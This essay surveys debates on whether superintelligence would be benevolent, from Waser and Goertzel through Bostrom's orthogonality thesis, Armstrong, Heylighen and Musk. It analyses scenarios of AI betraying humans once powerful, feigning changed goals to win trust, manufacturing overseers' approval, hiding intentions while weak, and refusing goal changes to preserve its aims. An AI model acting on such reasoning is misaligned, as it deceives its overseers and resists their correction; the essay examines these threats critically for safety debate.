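In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, the AI researcher Mark Waser (2008) argued that ethical behaviour is an attractor for systems that pursue goals, meaning a state they tend to reach from many starting points. Like Socrates, he blamed human wrongdoing on a lack of foresight and intelligence. He also proposed extending the definition of "intelligence" to include the desire to live and work with others for everyone's benefit, and said that a machine with this kind of intelligence would pose no risk to humanity's existence. That is true by definition, but a machine without this desire could still be brilliant at physics and persuasion, and we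 would have as much reason to fear it even if we used another word for its abilities.

Ben Goertzel, who led an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human ability, accepted part of Waser's idea. In *Ethics as an Attractor*, Goertzel (2008) thought that a society of roughly equal agents would plausibly develop some code of helping others, since an oppressed class of equals can eventually revolt. But he saw no reason to expect this where abilities differ enormously. If one class were far more able than another, he thought, members of each might treat their own class ethically while the stronger class exploited the weaker.

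Waser answered in the comments that slavery ended because it was less profitable than cooperation, not because the slaves revolted. Goertzel replied that enslaved people had never been much less capable than their owners. This is a good answer, because owners who used slaves only for physical labor wasted abilities that free people could use, but humans might have no comparable abilities to offer a superintelligence. Waser's history is also doubtful, since slaveholders in the American South fought a war to keep slavery.

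### A repeated game between unequals

Game theory can show how unequal selfish players can be before cooperation between them breaks down. In one game, two players meet repeatedly, and each time they both choose whether to cooperate or exploit the other. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If only one cooperates, the exploiter gets 5 and the cooperator 0. If neither cooperates, each gets 1. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in the computer tournaments that Hall cited. A program called tit-for-tat won them by cooperating first and then copying its opponent's last move.

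In a single round, exploiting the other player always earns more. In a repeated game, it can cost the exploiter future cooperation. Let *w* be the weight a player gives the next round compared with the present one. It is less than 1 because the player may be impatient or the relationship may end. Suppose each player cooperates until the other breaks faith, and never cooperates again after that. The totals are:

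Keep faith: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

Break faith: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

Multiplying both totals by (1 − w) shows that keeping faith is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which gives:

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A selfish player will therefore keep faith if the next round matters at least half as much to it as this one.

Suppose one player is much stronger, so it needs the other less and earns *d* points a round instead of 1 after a break. The same steps give w ≥ 2/(5 − d).

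| Stronger player's earnings per round after a break (d) | Weight needed on the next round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 |
| More than 3 | No weight is enough |

Above 3, the stronger player does better in every later round than it did while cooperating, so it loses nothing by defecting.

A machine that needs people to run its power stations and chip factories has a low *d*. As it builds robots to do those jobs, *d* rises. If the land and electricity that people use then become worth more to the machine than anything people do for it, *d* passes 3. The machine might keep all its promises for years and then begin to break them, without any change in its character. People could not prevent this by being more reliable partners, because the machine would no longer gain from their reliability.

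The calculation assumes that both players are selfish, like Kant's devils. A machine that cared about people would count harm to them as a loss to itself, and might keep cooperating however powerful it became. But then its benevolence would be protecting us, and the argument from cooperation would be unnecessary.

### Watchers, hidden powers and the cost of war

Waser argued in 2008 that anyone with enough foresight would see that ignoring others' interests works only briefly, before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, repeated this and reported the reply of Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman, who asked what would happen if the AI were too powerful for humans to threaten. Waser answered that many diverse minds do better than a single immense one, so sociability would always win eventually. But a group of diverse machines could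 have that advantage without any humans.

A better reply is that other powerful machines may be watching. Hall expected AIs to keep detailed records of one another's conduct, much as Moravec had. Suppose a machine would earn 3.5 points a round after betraying humanity, but distrust among other machines would reduce that by 2. Then *d* falls to 1.5 and the necessary weight falls to about 0.57, so cooperation can hold again. This works only if the other machines care how humans fare, and Goertzel's two classes show why they might not.

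Reputation also depends on the machine remaining recognisably the same, since one that changed enough could escape its bad record. Goertzel (2015), in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with the same title, suggested that victory in a struggle between superintelligences might go to those willing to replace themselves with very different successors.

A superintelligence might also worry that a stronger power exists somewhere, such as an older civilization, or that its makers are testing it in a simulation. Suppose it would earn 3.5 points a round after a betrayal, but nothing if a hidden power punished it. Its expected payoff would then fall below 3 only if the chance of punishment exceeded one in seven. If the punishment were harsher, a smaller chance would be enough. But the machine would also need evidence about what the hidden power wants, since an unknown power might equally punish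 it for wasting resources on humans.

The losses a machine would suffer in a war offer more reliable protection, although a patient machine may accept them. Suppose war takes 4 points from the machine once, so that it gets 1 point instead of 5 in the round when it attacks. That is 2 points less than it would get by cooperating, but it then gains half a point in every later round. With a weight of 0.7, those later gains are worth about 1.2 points now, less than the 2 it would lose, so the machine keeps the peace. With a weight of 0.9, they are worth 4.5, and it attacks. Once *d* is above 3, a longer view therefore makes betrayal more attractive, contrary to Hall's view that a long life would make machines honest.

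Waser conceded that a badly designed machine could be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem. By 2014 he thought a moral sense restrains people more than rationality does, and he wanted machines to have moral emotions they could not edit. He cited Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own rules. One of its rules had earned nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of whatever valuable ideas the program found. Its programmer eventually had to prevent the program from changing some of its code.

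In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon doubted that a hostile superintelligence could last. He thought that evolutionary pressures had made humans more benevolent, and that a mind too inflexible to respond to them might not survive, or even count as superintelligent. He also thought a machine could defeat itself by destroying whatever its goal depended on, as a chess player would by killing everyone who played chess. Fox had used our treatment of horses to show how little the strong need to care about the weak. Cannon replied by pointing to the growing influence of the animal rights movement.

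That movement is evidence that the strong can come to care about creatures that cannot repay or punish them. But its members act from sympathy, which evolution gave humans and which a machine might lack, so the movement does not show that kindness to the weak benefits the strong. A chess machine could keep one weak opponent and get rid of everyone else. A hostile superintelligence could kill us even if it did not last long. Cannon agreed with Fox that engineers should deliberately build in benevolence, and called neglecting this "far too risky".

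### What is possible and what is likely

Goertzel had once held the title of director of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which helped fund his AGI project. In 2010, commenters influenced by the institute told him they hoped the project would fail so that it wouldn't kill everyone. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) replied that AGI could cause human extinction but that he had seen no good argument that this was likely. He thought it possible that a mind with enough real-world intelligence would feel a connectedness with the universe that made it reluctant to crush other minds, though he was not "terribly certain" of this or of the opposite. He proposed building early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics before anyone decided whether to go further.

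His 2015 review made the same complaint about the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only what is possible "in principle". Goertzel wrote that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao. He wanted to know which goals very intelligent minds would actually have. He argued that people would build and teach the first AGIs, so these would not be chosen at random from all possible minds. He also thought it very unlikely that a superintelligence would devote itself to anything as stupid as making paperclips.

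Goertzel favoured David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's theory of "open-ended intelligence", in which real minds do not fundamentally consist of goals and ways of achieving them. A growing child becomes interested in different things, rather than just getting better at obtaining toys. Goertzel expected AGIs to outgrow their original goals in a similar way.

Goertzel was right that a thesis about which minds are possible doesn't establish how likely they are, and upbringing may well matter. But we call making paperclips stupid because we judge it by other things we care about, and the machine might not care about them. Open-ended growth could also lead a machine away from kindness as easily as towards it. Goertzel agreed that a self-modifying AGI would probably drop its original goals, and partly agreed that its later goals would have little in common with human values. He mainly disagreed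 that such a machine would then destroy us, since it might go off somewhere and leave us alone.

### Whether understanding a pain means caring about it

David Pearce's argument from empathy tries to make concern for others part of understanding them. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Pain feels bad to whoever has it, and this is a fact about the world.
2. A mind that represents someone's pain without its badness has missed that fact.
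3. A mind that missed nothing would represent everyone's pain as vividly as its own.
4. It would therefore be as concerned to relieve other people's pain as its own.

If this is right, favouring yourself is an intellectual mistake, like thinking that the Sun goes round your house.

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce admits that some sociopaths do well on IQ tests, know that their victims suffer and don't care. He answers that IQ tests measure only part of intelligence, and that these people understand suffering only partly. His model of fuller understanding is mirror-touch synaesthesia, in which people who see someone else touched feel the touch on their own bodies. People who felt the pain they inflicted in this way would have an immediate reason to stop.

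Skilled manipulators are a hard test for this argument because understanding their victims better lets them do more harm. A fraudster who courts a lonely widow online, and has been lonely himself, can tell from a short reply that she is having doubts and knows which message will comfort her. A torturer who was once a victim knows from experience what he inflicts, and can use that knowledge to choose his methods.

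Pearce could say that neither man fully feels his victim's pain while causing it. But if understanding requires fully feeling that pain, the fraudster succeeds without understanding his victim, and a superintelligence could presumably predict and steer us without understanding us. If understanding only requires knowing what the pain is like and what it will make someone do, both men understand their victims and are still cruel.

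Even sharing the pain might not be enough. A nurse who felt all her patients' pain would want it to stop, but she could stop feeling it by leaving the ward. A machine could switch off the connection, or painlessly kill everyone who was suffering. The argument needs a further premise to reach equal concern for everyone. A reply posted under Pearce's essay adds that a full-spectrum mind would not believe in separate, lasting selves and so, if rational, would aim at the wellbeing of all. If no real boundary separates my pain from yours, it makes little sense to relieve only mine. But this theory of personal identity is controversial, and a mind could know exactly how every creature feels without accepting it.

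Pearce himself doubts that mutual understanding would make present-day humans kind. He thinks that if we could read one another's minds, most of us would find it traumatic and most relationships would collapse, because so many of our thoughts are unkind.

The reader G. Gordon Worley III objected that humans empathise by reusing the machinery with which they model themselves, and that a superintelligence might model others in some other way. It could then predict their feelings without sharing them. The reply conceded that an AI with no feelings could still take over the world, and said only that it would not be a full-spectrum superintelligence. Pearce likewise accepts that a digital computer might convert the world into bliss or misery with no insight into what it was doing. His argument therefore does not cover some of the machines people have most reason to fear.

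Pearce also admits that such a mind would probably not choose to keep a world with "omnivorous killer apes" like present-day humans in it. He writes that it could not wantonly hurt you, but it might turn your matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel". If he is right, such minds would be impartially good, but most people would want some say in whether they were transformed in this way.

### The superintelligence that misses the point

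Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, made a narrower claim, often called the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. In a familiar story, programmers tell a machine to make humans happy and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argued that it is incoherent to suppose a machine could be clever enough to overpower humanity and still think kindness might mean forcing people into something they violently oppose.

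Loosemore thought such stories assume a machine that reasons with explicit symbols and treats its conclusions as certain. But a superintelligence would know that its probabilities could be wrong, that its concepts fit the world imperfectly and that its programmers make mistakes. If its programmers told it that the drip plan came from a design error, it could hardly reply "I don't care" without contradicting what it knew about itself. He expected even a badly designed machine to notice the contradiction and rebuild itself to be safe. In a later version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he wrote only that it would make itself "(probably) safer".

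A commenter in the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replied that a machine can doubt its beliefs without ever treating its goal as a mistake. Suppose its goal is to bring human brain chemistry as close as possible to a recorded pattern, and it puts people on a drip to do this. The programmers can convince it that it has misread a blood test. If they tell it that they never wanted the drip, it learns something true about them but has not failed by its own standard. It can say "I don't care" without contradiction, as a fraudster could if the widow he was cheating told him that he was hurting her.

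Loosemore's argument is stronger when applied to designs that require the machine to check with its programmers. Yudkowsky had warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. His question is a good one if consultation is a rule about what the machine may do, but if approval is a score for the machine to maximise, manufacturing approval is an efficient way to raise it.

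He also preferred machines that balance many weak constraints at once, as brains do, to machines that maximise one explicit quantity. He pointed out that about seven billion human minds already worked this way, while nobody had built a logical machine with general human ability. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are closer to the design he favoured. But some humans commit murder, so this design does not guarantee good behaviour.

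### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also thought that a superintelligence would understand what people meant, but he did not expect intelligence to make it good. In 2001 he proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their basic emotional values, so that they felt "unconditional love for all humans". *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) called for a public movement to make governments regulate the motives of such machines. Under his proposal, people who wanted to move their minds into superior hardware would also have to accept modified values.

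Yudkowsky objected that a machine trained to value smiles might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that this scenario assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. In his 2005 essay he had dismissed a similar objection about smiling dolls as absurd, because it relied on the idea that humans would recognise people and their happiness better than a superintelligence would. He added that machines should keep relearning the categories their values depend on.

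Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) with a story he said might not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then correctly sorted 100 photographs it had never seen, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. In the same way, a set of smiling and frowning faces fits both the concept Hibbard wanted and one that includes tiny smiley faces, so the examples do not determine which concept the machine learns.

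Hibbard was surely right that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a happy person. But if engineers have fixed the machine's values with an earlier, cruder classifier, its later knowledge does not automatically correct them. It may see the difference and still value both. Relearning the category of happiness would help only if something kept it tied to what people want, and a machine that valued human verdicts would have a motive to influence them. In 2004 Hibbard had revised his plan so that expressions of human agreement would help define happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine might then mass-produce things resembling programmers who said yes.

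By 2005 Hibbard wanted machines to value long-term life satisfaction over immediate pleasure, and to help the least happy people first. He saw that such a machine might kill someone incurably miserable to raise its score, so he suggested that it count the dead as maximally unhappy. This would remove that motive for killing, but he had to foresee the problem to prevent it, and a superintelligence could find other harmful ways to raise its score that he had not imagined.

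Yudkowsky added that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not make the machine safe. While it was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would appear to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. A commenter on the post thought that an early machine clever enough to foresee this would have a stronger reason to behave well, because it would need to avoid alarming its programmers. It might even tell them that it had grasped the objective morality behind their training.

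## The opposing view that intelligence can serve any goal

Yudkowsky's replies to Hibbard dealt with one design, so anyone who still believed in benevolent machines could propose another. Between 2003 and 2013, several critics argued that a machine's skill at reaching its goals does not determine what those goals are, whatever its design. A much older prediction about superintelligence had already made the benefits conditional on the machine's character.

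### A docile machine and its designers

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpassed the intellectual abilities of the cleverest human. Designing machines is one of those abilities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge quoted the condition in full in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but people who repeat the passage often leave the condition out, according to Gizmodo.

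Good did not argue that intelligence would make the machine docile. His condition was that the machine would tell people how to control it, but it would do so only if it was already cooperating. Even so, Good began his paper by stating that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom left it to the designers to make the machine docile, because he still held that a machine could think well about morality without caring about it. Suppose they gave it the sole goal of winning an election for their candidate. It might understand fairness better than any philosopher and use that understanding to write speeches that made an unfair policy sound fair. Bostrom also thought that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. The designers might then have no time to notice and correct a badly chosen goal.

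### Three routes from intelligence to kindness

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) asked how greater intelligence and knowledge could lead a machine to treat people well. They considered three routes: kindness might benefit the machine, the machine might acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that each route was either insufficient or unlikely to work for a highly intelligent machine without deliberate design and the right conditions.

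The first route is the argument from cooperation. In a talk that Cannon summarised, Fox said that this kind of benevolence depends on other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward. Humans might be unable to do any of this to a superintelligence. LessWrong's *Benevolence* (2012), an encyclopedia entry that Fox edited, accordingly limits the argument to machines roughly as powerful as we are. This limit is consistent with the repeated game between unequal players.

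A lasting disposition could survive that change. Imagine a machine that needs a company's data centre and expects to outgrow the company within ten years. The managers refuse to let the machine use it because they know that by then it will have no selfish reason to keep its promises. But the machine might be able to rewrite itself to value keeping its promise to the company for its own sake, and let the company's engineers inspect the result. It would get the data centre, and ten years later it would still want to keep its word. Bostrom later described the same possibility, in which an agent makes keeping its commitments a final goal so that others will deal with it.

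This is the most promising of the three routes, because a selfish machine could take it and end up trustworthy. It works only if the engineers can tell a real change from a pretence. If they can't, the machine gets the same data centre by pretending and stays free to break its promise later. People also have to demand the change while the machine still needs them, so they have to plan for this route in advance. Even then, they get only the commitments they thought to ask for.

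On the third route, the machine comes to care about humans for their own sake. People sometimes change in this way. A man might begin volunteering at a hospice to impress his employer and, after a year, visit the patients because he is fond of them. LessWrong compares such changes to a moral shift that Kant described, but calls them unlikely in a sufficiently powerful machine. Changing its goals would usually make the machine less likely to achieve its current ones, so it has a reason to keep them.

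### Bostrom's thesis and what he meant by intelligence

In 2012 Bostrom named the general claim the orthogonality thesis. He asked readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. According to the thesis, an agent could exist at more or less any point on the graph. A superintelligence could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or about calculating the decimals of pi.

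Nick Bostrom thought people found it hard to believe that intelligence can serve any goal because they had met only human minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of minds that could exist. He borrowed another example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that old science fiction magazines showed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would be attracted to human women. Someone who expects a superintelligence to enjoy learning and care about others may be making the same mistake.

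The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions do little to support the claim that superintelligence will be benevolent, because cruel or indifferent goals take no more memory to hold than kind ones.

Bostrom defined intelligence narrowly, as skill at planning and choosing means. He distinguished it from rationality in the richer sense that some philosophers use. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered such a preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at arranging his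 life so that all his pain fell on Tuesdays.

Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at choosing means because he wanted to predict what powerful machines would do, and a machine that plans well can change the world whether or not a philosopher would call it rational. This definition can make his thesis look trivial, since skill at choosing means doesn't determine the ends. He thought the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, because a machine might plan very well without ever forming those beliefs.

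The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon suspected that the argument that AI is an existential risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* (2021), a post by one of them, sets out the argument. The first premise is that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. Together these imply that there could be an uncontrollable machine with goals that conflict with our survival. Müller and Cannon objected that the first premise requires general intelligence, while the second requires only skill at choosing means. They suggested that a machine able to think about anything could also think about whether its goals were worth having.

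Häggström (2021) defended the argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. The objection can be answered, because a machine can examine a goal without giving it up. To judge whether the decimals of pi are worth calculating, it needs a standard of worth. If its only standard is how many decimals it will produce, it will conclude that they are. A moral realist can say that moral facts supply a better standard, but must then explain why the machine would use it.

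### Armstrong's arguments

Bostrom stated the thesis but defended it only briefly. Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at Oxford, tried to supply the missing arguments in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He began by admitting that the thesis "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He set those aside, along with goals so complicated that the agent would need years to check what they were. He then defended the thesis first for ideal agents, then for machines about as able as humans, and finally for superintelligences that people might build.

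For ideal agents, Armstrong relied on AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect reward-seeker. AIXI pursues whatever its reward measures, whether that is healthy children or paperclips. No computer could run it, so Armstrong imagined asking such an agent to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would serve the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must say that, for some goals, even this designer would fail, no training or evolution could produce such a machine, and a rich human society devoted to the goal for a million years could not build one. Armstrong added that if the society itself counts as an intelligent agent, deniers must also say it could not pursue the goal effectively. That is hard to believe about paperclips, because a determined country could make enormous numbers of them.

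He argued that machines of human ability could have widely different goals because humans do. People include saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists, and engineers who can build a mind like ours can presumably build one like any of these. For goals no human has, he proposed a machine with two parts, one threatening the other as a gunman threatens a victim. The threatened part would plan well and have survival as its main goal. The other part, which would be much simpler, would count paperclips and delete the planner if the count fell.

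This machine would behave as if it cared about paperclips, but its planner would care about survival and would have a strong reason to disable the counter. The example therefore shows that someone could direct a capable mind towards a strange task, which is enough to make the mind dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the mind could have that task as its final goal. Armstrong suggested that a humanlike planner would come to adopt the goal, as some hostages come to side with their captors.

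Armstrong's case against convergence, the idea that all superintelligences would end up with the same few goals, is stronger. If people expected convergence on morality, criminals would try to build a machine that avoided it, and so would any early AI trying to keep its own goals while improving itself. For convergence to hold, every such attempt would have to fail, however determined. Armstrong also quoted an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

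He then considered an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions accurately. Someone could connect an oracle to a less intelligent machine with any goal, and the machine could ask what each available action would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal. Someone who believes superintelligence will be benevolent might reply that a truly superintelligent oracle would refuse to help a murderer. They would then need to explain how getting better at prediction, which every superintelligence needs in order to plan, would give a machine scruples.

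Armstrong claimed only that high intelligence places very little constraint on the goals of machines that people could build, and he did not think he had proved the thesis for them. He wrote that designers should take this claim mainly as a warning that they must work to give a machine good goals.

### Why a machine would keep its goals

Fox and Shulman argued that the third route failed because a machine would resist changing what it cared about. In 2012 Bostrom called this "goal-content integrity". Suppose a machine's only final goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible, and its owners offer to replace this with concern for hospital patients. The machine predicts that it will calculate 10³⁰ decimals if it keeps its goal, or calculate 10¹⁵ and cure millions of people if it accepts the new one. It compares these futures using its current goal, so it gives the cures no weight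 and refuses. Even if it knows that it would be glad of the change afterward, it gives that no weight either, because being glad wouldn't increase the number of decimals.

The argument applies only to final goals, and it implies that a machine would keep good ones as well as bad ones. For example, a machine that cared about patients would refuse to become one whose goal was to calculate pi.

In 1999 Bostrom had treated final goals as stable by definition. In 2012 he instead argued that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals, and he listed cases in which other reasons could outweigh it. An agent might change a goal to win the trust of others, or because storing a rarely used part of the goal takes too many resources. It might also have the final goal of becoming compassionate. People sometimes choose such changes too. A couple who don't much like children may decide to have one, knowing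 that they will come to love it.

Cannon objected that this reasoning assumes a mind with unusually orderly goals. Natural minds, and even existing programs, have competing goals whose influence shifts with the situation. This is a fair criticism, and Bostrom accepted that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. A superintelligence with conflicting goals might resolve the conflict by dropping some of them, possibly the benevolent ones.

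A machine that keeps a goal indifferent to human welfare could still be harmless if it had no reason to interfere with us. Bostrom argued that most goals would give it a reason, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer threats. Even a machine whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

### From possible goals to probable ones

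Later writers often treated the orthogonality thesis as a settled result. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of reasons people give for not worrying about AI, describes the argument that advanced machines will be kind because humans have become less violent as they have advanced. It answers that Bostrom's thesis "directly demonstrated" that superintelligence doesn't imply benevolence. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) repeats this answer and adds that some intelligent people in sophisticated societies have not been benevolent.

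Both surveys use the thesis to support more than it can. The thesis itself needs support, and it concerns only which agents are possible, while the extrapolation concerns what usually happens. The thesis could be true whether 999 of every thousand superintelligences people build turn out to be kind or murderous. It therefore refutes only the view that intelligence guarantees goodness, much as Goertzel had complained with his three-headed chicken.

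Bostrom wrote in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what is possible, does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal we like, including one that respects humans. He separately claimed that a machine devoted to calculating pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That was reasonable when people imagined programmers writing a machine's goal in code, since "calculate pi" takes much less code than "be fair". It is less convincing for language models, because their developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing and have no single line of code in which to write a final goal.

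Fox had tried to show by counting that harmful goals are probable, not just possible. According to Cannon, he argued that humans could survive in very few of the vastly many possible arrangements of the universe's atoms, so most complex goals would be incompatible with our welfare. But this makes disaster likely only if the goal is selected by something like chance. Bricklayers regularly build houses, even though most ways of arranging ten thousand bricks are not houses. Fox's argument has force to the extent that AI developers lack comparable skill. Armstrong made the related point that if designers often miss the goal they aim at, their mistakes could produce machines with many different goals, and there is no obvious reason why the mistakes should all lead to kindness.

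### Intelligence that grew up with values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) rejects the thesis's premise that intelligence and values are separable. He argues that in living things the two evolved together and neither works without the other. Values direct a mind's attention to the few facts that matter to it. Eyes, for example, pick out food and danger and largely ignore the background. An animal that spits out a bitter berry both dislikes the taste and predicts that the berry will make it ill.

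Heylighen argues that a mind without such a filter could not cope with the world. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A language model writing a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has

10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

possible answers. No computer could examine them all. Researchers call this the frame problem. On Heylighen's view, a machine that judged every option only by its effect on paperclip production would face the problem in full, and would never become capable enough to threaten anyone.

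He says language models avoid the problem because they continue a text in a way that people would find plausible, and they absorb human values as they learn what is plausible. A model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will write "wrong" and not "a type of motor sport". Asked to design a paperclip factory, it would never propose human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these systems.

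One reply is that chess programs beat every human player without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, because they quickly estimate which positions look promising. Those estimates serve only the goal of winning. Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb work in narrow fields like chess but doubts that they extend to the wider world. A general agent would need many more of them, but a filter for relevance need not be a moral one. A burglar walking down a street quickly notices unlocked windows and sleeping dogs because he knows what he wants.

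Heylighen's account of evolution also gives little support to the belief that superintelligence will be benevolent. He writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, so the values that developed alongside animal intelligence were mostly not kind. His hope for AI rests instead on models learning from human texts and on people keeping the models they find useful. This is the argument from training, and it could fail even if every intelligence needs values of some kind.

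Heylighen thinks the texts are mostly decent and very unlikely to contain criminal plans. But crime novels, trial records and histories of war contain many such plans, and a model that predicts these texts well has to learn how both murderers and judges reason. Heylighen also says that developers must train models to refuse requests for bomb instructions and blackmail notes. That training would be unnecessary if models always acquired scruples along with the knowledge.

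Dung gives tentative reasons to think that the orthogonality thesis would hold for a superintelligence built with methods close to today's, especially reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour the developers choose to reward. A company could take a model that had learned medicine and good manners from books and reward it for selling patients treatments they didn't need. The model would have to keep its medical knowledge to do this well, but not any concern for the patients.

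Heylighen's objection makes the paperclip machine a poor forecast of what current methods will produce. A model that learned from human writing is more likely to have many conflicting values, as people do. But people with such values can still do terrible things. Armstrong observed that some will organise the logistics of a genocide because it is their job.

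## What founders and laboratory leaders have claimed since 2023

Very few of the people now building powerful AI have said publicly that a superintelligence will be good because it is intelligent. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among more than 350 executives and engineers who signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics site at the University of Texas. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the company leaders who give such warnings today were already giving them before they had companies.

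Most of the optimism among founders and laboratory leaders concerns what AI could do for us once engineers have made it safe. A smaller group thinks AI may rightly take humanity's place. Elon Musk has come closest to claiming that superintelligence will be benevolent.

### Musk's argument from curiosity

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. In remarks reported by Fortune (2023), he said the safest AI to build would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He expected such an AI to be on humanity's side because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI taught to be good might start doing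 the opposite.

In February 2026 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a fuller version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. xAI gives its machine the mission of understanding the universe.
2. Only an intelligence that exists can understand anything, so the machine will want intelligence to last, to grow and to take many forms.
3. One of the things it will want to understand is how humanity develops.
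4. Killing us would free enough resources for only a few more robots, and the machine would lose everything it could have learned from us.
5. It will therefore keep us and help us to expand.

In this argument, the designers choose the machine's goal, and the machine then uses its intelligence to work out that humans are worth keeping. That could protect us even if the machine isn't benevolent.

The fourth step has some merit. Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that could build solar panels in space would gain very little by taking Earth's share. Bostrom made a similar point in 1998, saying that the universe could spare some resources for a few inefficient humans. But a curious machine would learn less about humanity from each additional person, so it might decide that a few closely watched towns were enough.

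Patel pointed out that humans also want to understand the universe and have not tried to spread chimpanzees across it. Musk answered that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead set aside protected land for them. When Patel asked whether this was the best that humans could hope for, Musk said that Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilization, and that he would remind it who its "daddy" was. Chimpanzees have fared worse than his answer suggests. Scientists in American laboratories infected them with hepatitis for decades because their resemblance to humans made them interesting to study.

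Alexander had centered his reply to Musk on this problem in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. A curious superintelligence might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might keep people in tanks, or dissect a few thousand and then study simulations instead. Even if it found happy humans interesting, it could lose interest once it had learned what it wanted to know. He noted that researchers have built colonies of contented rats and then gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

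Patel also asked why the machine would not turn our atoms into something more interesting than humans. Musk replied that it would want variety as well as numbers, and that a few more identical robots would not make up for losing a whole species. But the machine could replace us with a thousand new species and end up with more variety.

Seeking truth does not guarantee benevolence. Patel observed that Soviet and Nazi physicists had made real discoveries. Musk answered that scientists trapped in a system need not believe in it, and cited the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, whom he said the Nazis had nearly executed for wanting to go to the moon. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944, but he is a poor example for Musk's purpose because concentration camp prisoners built his missiles, and thousands of them died. He had to get the facts about fuel and steering right to make the missiles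 fly, but he could know the truth about the prisoners and still carry on.

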